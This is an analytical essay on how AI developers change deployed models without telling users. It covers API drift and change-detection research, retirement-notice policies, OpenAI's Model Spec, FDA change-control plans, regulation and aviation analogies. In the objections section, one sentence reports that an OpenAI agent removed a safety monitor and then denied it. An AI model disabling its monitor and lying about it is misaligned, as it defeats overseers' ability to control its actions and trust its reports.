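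Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 labeled nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so its score was close to chance.

A crude rule could have matched the March score, even though that score looks much better than guessing. A model that called every number prime unless it was even or ended in 5 would get all the primes right, and about 67% of the composite numbers in that range. Its average score would be (100% + 67%) ÷ 2, or about 84%. This does not show that GPT-4 used such a rule, and when the researchers read eight of its March answers, they found mostly sound reasoning. But the score alone is not proof that GPT-4 was good at testing for primes.

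The change in behaviour is much clearer. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to think step by step. In March it did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it usually gave only the answer, in about four characters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in a talk that October that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the model. That matters to someone judging AI progress, but it is less helpful to a business whose software still sends the prompt that stopped working between March and June.

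### Monitoring models for silent changes

Repeating a large set of questions every day is expensive, and researchers have developed cheaper methods. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, which is a word or part of a word. Some services also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (the logarithms of their probabilities). These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers average them over many requests and compare two periods:

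S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ − a₂|

Here n is the number of different tokens returned, and a₁ and a₂ are a token's average log probability in the first and second periods. To test whether S could be this large by chance, they mix the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate S, repeating this many times. If random splits rarely produce an S as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

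In the laboratory, this method detected a single extra step of training. The researchers then checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. In this part, they flagged only very large jumps in S because they had no record of the actual changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details.

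They found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked, and Anthropic was not among the ten providers. Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method also cannot show whether a provider has changed the model or only the equipment that runs it.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. The method sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to its minimum, so the model normally gives the same first token every time. It then looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. On these prompts the model alternates between answers, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

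If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), so one prompt is not enough. The probability of this happening by chance on five independent prompts is (¼)⁵, or about one in 1,000. The researchers used up to five prompts with three answers each, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

They monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and identified eight changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven have no direct confirmation. Checking a service every hour would have cost about 52 cents a year on average, which many businesses could afford. The method doesn't work on services that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token isn't visible.

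Developers can't tell from a warning of this kind whether the answers have become worse. *You've Changed* (2025), a paper on detecting changes from generated text, recommends using the warning to narrow the search for a fault. If an application suddenly starts failing on the day the model changed, its developers can investigate that change first. They still need their own test questions to find out what went wrong.

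Faults like Anthropic's misrouting are harder to detect because they affect only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the related case of a provider that secretly answers a fraction of requests with a different model. Its method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the promised model, and allows for harmless differences in settings that affect all the answers. When 10% of answers came from another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that used the promised model.

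Sonnet 4's misrouting began at 0.8% of requests, far below the level in that test, and peaked at 16%. The tests also used models with public weights, so researchers could calculate how surprising an answer was. Outsiders cannot do this for Claude, and they depend largely on Anthropic to find and report such faults.

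## Rules and routines for announcing AI changes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules about how long their models will stay available and how they will tell customers about retirements. Most of these rules protect businesses that build products on the models through a programming interface (API). People who use the chat applications depend on release notes and public documents about how the models should behave. Medical regulators require much more from the makers of AI devices.

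### Retirement notices for businesses

A business can pin a model, meaning keep using the same version, by putting a dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 in its software. A name ending in "latest" switches the software to the newest version whenever the developer releases one. Pinning lasts only until the developer retires the model, so the business also needs enough notice to move to another one.

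OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google promised two weeks' notice for preview models and for changes to "latest" names, and said its stable models "usually don't change".

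| Developer | Minimum notice to API customers | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants; previews may get about two weeks | The API no longer accepts them |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The API returns an error |
| Google | Two weeks for previews and for changes to "latest" names | A newer model may answer instead |

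OpenAI and Anthropic both email customers using a model that is due to retire. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a business can check them automatically every day. GPT-5 customers got the full six months' notice, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October, OpenAI gave customers only three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained that this was "without required notice". The complaint seems fair on the wording of the policy, unless OpenAI was relying on its exception for safety and compliance. OpenAI didn't give a reason in its list of retirements.

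Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model than it used to. Claude 2 customers had six months in 2025, but every notice on Anthropic's list since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing an earliest possible retirement date for each current model. For example, it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.

Airlines have more control over updates than AI customers do. Four large US airlines have stayed on the 737 MAX's old U13 software for years. AI customers usually cannot keep an old model this way, because it runs on the developer's computers. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to move to other models and deprives researchers of models they are studying.

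### When a fixed name leads to a different model

On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had earlier used gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable name, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks. The release notes announced the retirements and the rerouting in the same entry, so customers who relied on the notes had no time to test the replacements.

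Google gave more warning for later changes. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reprints a notice of 2 November that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. In another notice, on 1 December, Google gave customers two weeks' warning that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon. It warned that Carbon might spend longer reasoning on complex tasks, which could make answers slower and more expensive. The notice is useful because it identifies a likely problem and the settings to check.

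Rerouting keeps a customer's app running even if its owner missed the notice. If Google rejected the requests instead, the app would stop working, but the failure would alert the owner. With rerouting, the app may behave differently for weeks before anyone connects the difference with the model. Continuity probably matters more for a product that suggests recipes, while a business that uses the model to screen job applications might prefer an error.

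Google has also used the stricter method. Google Cloud explained in its documentation for business customers that requests to retired models typically return an error. It blocked new access one month before the retirement date so that nobody would start building on a model that would soon be unavailable.

Customers have to find out for themselves what a replacement model will change. OpenAI advises them to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. It is phasing out its own evaluation tools, which are due to shut down on 30 November 2026, and has referred customers to another product, Promptfoo.

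Checking a pinned model for silent changes may also become harder. One of the cheap methods described earlier depends on setting the temperature to its minimum. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects that setting, and Google deprecated it in July 2026.

### What ordinary chat users get

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI updated "chat-latest", the API name for the newest model in paid versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its *Changelog* that it would change this model regularly, and recommended the GPT-6.2 family for products in regular use. OpenAI therefore recommends that businesses build on a different model from the one ChatGPT subscribers use every day.

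Chat users also lose old models sooner than API customers do. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice that it would remove the reasoning model o3 from the menu. API customers can use it until 11 December, more than three months longer. The software developer Hong writes in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to be removed from the menu on Claude's website on 15 May 2026. Anthropic kept it available to API customers until 30 November.

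Chat users sometimes get no notice of a change inside the product. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, the Gemini app showed no notice of the change, according to 9to5Google (2025). Release notes inform only the people who look for them, and OpenAI's have sometimes omitted changes.

System cards, which developers publish with major new models, are more thorough and describe how the developer tested the model's abilities and risks. They are useful to researchers and journalists, but they are organised around risks rather than what will change for existing users. The card for Claude Fable 5 did little to warn users about the model's hidden limits.

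There are good reasons to treat businesses differently. A small change in format can break thousands of automated requests, whereas a person in a chat can rephrase the question. But businesses can also run tests before they switch, which most chat users can't do. Chat users receive the least notice and have the fewest ways to discover a change.

### OpenAI's Model Spec as a notice to users

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is a public description of how its models should behave. It includes limits that nobody can override and defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is meant mainly for people, including users, rather than for the models.

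The Spec resembles a pilot's manual, but it describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the current models may behave differently. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of the models. It also covers only the model, while users deal with a product that includes memory, monitoring and other features. A revision to the Spec therefore gives users little idea of when ChatGPT will change, and ChatGPT can also change without one.

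OpenAI argues that publishing the Model Spec, its target for how models should behave, helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. When OpenAI released a sycophantic update in April 2025, the Spec already included an instruction against sycophancy. Anyone who consulted it could have concluded that the flattery was a fault, though they could not have predicted the flattery from it.

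OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. The revision also adjusted some defaults and removed much of the detailed style guidance.

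Removing the style guidance may make sense for training, since a capable model needs fewer formatting instructions, but it makes the Spec less useful for anticipating updates. Most of the changes OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in 2026 concerned tone, length and phrasing, which the Spec now covers in less detail.

According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Readers on 29 October could not tell from this statement which of the new defaults already applied. The release note of the same day, with its notice that free users should expect less flattering replies, was a much better guide for those users.

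The length of the Spec also makes changes hard to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, used a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions. He found many small edits and concluded that the two versions were similar in philosophy and in practice. He criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves readers unsure what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, where users would most want to know whether a model will behave differently.

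Anyone can make the same comparison, because OpenAI publishes dated versions. But when it released an earlier version in 2025, OpenAI said it would not write a blog post about every update, so readers have to check for changes and work out what they mean.

### Change plans for AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. If a company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This rule works poorly for AI software, which companies may want to retrain regularly. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

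The FDA had already tried the idea. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, AI software that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future changes. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), recommends that each plan have three parts:

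- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and including only changes that the company can test.
- A modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and what all of them would do together.

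The company decides on its tests and pass marks before it makes the change. If the new version fails, the company does not release it and records the failure. This removes the temptation to lower a standard once an attractive update is ready. OpenAI faced a similar temptation with its sycophantic update, which it released despite its expert testers' doubts.

OpenAI blamed the sycophancy in that update on several changes acting together. An FDA plan would have required OpenAI to assess their combined effects in advance, but this would have helped only if someone had thought to measure sycophancy.

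Some harmful changes can also meet a pass mark. Suppose a device detects 92 of 100 strokes in a set of brain scans, and its plan requires any new version to detect at least 92. A retrained version detects six of the eight strokes that the old one missed, but misses four that the old one caught (negative flips). It passes because it detects 94 in total (88 + 6). Doctors who had learned to rely on the device for scans like those four would be worse off. A company could guard against this by adding a limit on negative flips to its plan.

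The FDA also expects a device's labelling, which includes its instructions for use, to state that the device contains AI and has an authorised plan, so that users know updates may change how it performs. After an update, the company should revise the labelling to describe what changed and how well the device now works. The plan should explain how users will learn about updates, for example through a version history. The law also lets the FDA require a plan to include notification if the device does not work as intended.

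An FDA plan covers a device with a defined medical purpose, and changes outside the plan may need a new application. A general chatbot has no comparably defined purpose, so its developer could not write a plan for everything it does, but could write one for a particular setting. For example, before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, it could have set a minimum score on difficult programming tasks and decided how to tell users who did not see the dialog box.

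### Duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include details such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

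SB 53 makes these reports public but does not require them to compare a model with its previous version. A developer could comply without mentioning that a model now gives shorter answers or makes new mistakes in tax calculations. Large developers also decide for themselves when a modification is substantial, although they must publish how they decide. The changes that caused trouble in Claude Code in 2026 altered default settings, stored context and system instructions, and would probably not have counted as substantial.

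The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document every model and to notify the European Commission within two weeks if one poses systemic risk, as The Next Web (2026) explained when Google released its third Flash model in six weeks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets out what happens when a model changes.

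Under the code's transparency chapter, companies keep their technical documentation up to date and save earlier versions. They give information to the Commission's AI Office on request and to businesses that build the model into their own products. Under the safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, companies send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They must update the report if a change would materially undermine their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before making it.

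More kinds of change are likely to count under the EU code than in California. Extra training can require a new report, and so can new tools or more computing power for each answer, even though neither alters the model's weights. Information disclosed under the code goes mainly to regulators and businesses. The public gets summaries of the safety reports only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

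Neither California nor the EU code requires a company to tell chat users how the behavior of a model they already use will change. Similarly, the disclosure rules that Congress wrote after the MAX crashes require aircraft manufacturers to inform the FAA, not pilots. But the FAA then decides what pilots need to learn from those disclosures, and no equivalent body does this for chat users.

### Lessons drawn from aviation

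Mongan and Kohli (2020), two radiologists, compared MCAS with medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Life*. They drew five lessons for hospitals:

- AI that people add to improve safety can create new ways for things to go wrong.
- AI depends on its inputs, so hospitals need to check those inputs and plan for bad ones.
- People who work with an AI system need to know it is there and receive training on how it can fail.
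- AI that acts automatically should make its actions clear and let people override it.
- Regulation is necessary but may not be enough to protect patients.

The third lesson applies most directly to updates. A hospital might add software that changes the order in which radiologists see scans, moving suspected emergencies to the top. Radiologists who aren't told may assume that scans still appear in order of arrival, and that an urgent case will reach them in time. MCAS similarly changed how an aircraft behaved when pilots were already familiar with it.

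Mongan and Kohli argued by analogy and did not test whether training would prevent errors. The analogy also fits some medical AI systems better than others. A radiologist who examines every scan can often correct a program that marks suspicious areas, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer by itself. Their fourth lesson accounts for this difference by requiring more of systems that act automatically.

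Endsley, an engineer known for her work on pilots' awareness of their situation, applied the aviation research to cars in *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017). She drove her own Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences with its automated features. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, poor driver training and difficulty forming a mental model of the car. Tesla also changed the software between drives, so what she had learned could be out of date by the next drive.

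Endsley's experience was close to that of a chatbot user, since she had no instructor and learned largely by using the system. But she was one driver, and a specialist who knew what problems to look for. Her study shows that these problems can occur in ordinary driving, but not how often. It also cannot separate surprises caused by Tesla's updates from those caused by a new car and unfamiliar road conditions.

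Other researchers have given similar advice without starting from accidents. Amershi and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, proposed 18 guidelines and had 49 designers apply them to 20 AI products. Two of the guidelines advise developers to limit disruptive changes when they update a system and to tell users when it gains or changes capabilities.

### Objections and replies

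OpenAI doubts that written rules can capture a model's behaviour. It compares the Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case, and notes that training cannot cover every situation either. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly in a new situation. Endsley wrote in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the harder it is for people to understand. An AI developer that does not know how an update will affect millions of different requests cannot describe those effects in a manual the way an aircraft manufacturer can describe what a mode does.

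OpenAI replies that published rules are useful even when they are incomplete. They give people a standard to measure behaviour against, and they make the developer state openly when its intentions change. OpenAI has also published tests that compare its models with the Spec, which could reveal some differences that nobody predicted. This answers only part of the objection, because a notice based on intentions and tests will still miss some changes. But developers often know of specific changes, such as a lower default reasoning effort, and can tell users about those.

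In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) thought that decades of cockpit automation held lessons for cars, but stressed that drivers lack the extensive training pilots receive. Drivers may also have only a second or so to react, whereas pilots at cruising altitude usually have longer. Chatbot users have even less preparation than drivers, who need a licence, and nobody can require hundreds of millions of people to take a course before a model changes.

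Endsley responded by calling for better design as well as better training. She proposed guidelines for displays that would help drivers understand what the automation was doing. A chatbot, for example, might show which model answered. Mongan and Kohli's advice is more practical in workplaces, because a hospital or law firm can train its staff even if OpenAI cannot. The lack of training is a strong argument against copying differences training for the general public, and a reason to make notices simpler, since users have nothing else to rely on.

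Updates may also come too quickly for anyone to keep up. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues made this argument against retraining users after each update, and updates have since become more frequent. Google released three Flash models between 21 July and 2 September 2026. A user who had learned when to trust the first would have had to start again twice. Even a careful developer might struggle to test and describe the differences in the time available.

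One reply is the FDA's plans, which let a company settle the tests and the form of the notice once and then use them for many updates. Another, from Amershi and colleagues, is to make fewer disruptive changes. Developers control their own release schedules, and with GPT-5.1, OpenAI kept older models available for three months while people adjusted. But running old models takes computing power, and delaying updates keeps improvements from users, including repairs to dangerous faults. It would make sense to release those repairs quickly and give more notice of changes to a model's manner or working method.

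In an April 2025 TED interview, Sam Altman argued that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. A pilot may have seconds to recover from an unexpected dive, but most people who get a bad answer from an AI can ask again. OpenAI also withdrew the sycophantic update within days. On this view, aviation's precautions would slow AI down to prevent harms that developers can usually reverse.

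OpenAI has since given a reason to doubt that this will remain true. It wrote in March 2026 that as models become more capable and act more independently, "the cost of ambiguity increases". Its Spec has guidance for AI agents on avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises. An agent that deletes files or sends money can do damage that a better answer will not repair. The damage may also be hard to discover. According to Constantin, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A developer can restore an old model in a day, but this does not undo decisions people have already made on the new model's advice. Altman's argument is therefore much stronger for a chatbot that drafts emails than for one that people consult about medicines or allow to act for them.

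The objection to constant notices comes from research on consumer law. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that people rarely read disclosures, often misunderstand those they read, and seldom make better decisions as a result. Each new notice also competes with all the others for attention. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested whether people read online terms by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. If OpenAI announced every small adjustment to ChatGPT, users would probably learn to dismiss the announcements, including the important ones.

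Calo (2012) replied to this kind of scepticism in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*. He agreed that long texts often fail but thought it too early to give up on notice, because people can also be informed through the experience of using a product. For example, people near a phone camera can hear its shutter sound and know that someone has taken a picture. An AI developer could similarly mark the first few answers from a new model, or warn only the people whose usual tasks the update affects. Someone using Claude to write software would then see a warning about lower reasoning effort when they started a difficult job, and could raise the effort before the work went wrong.
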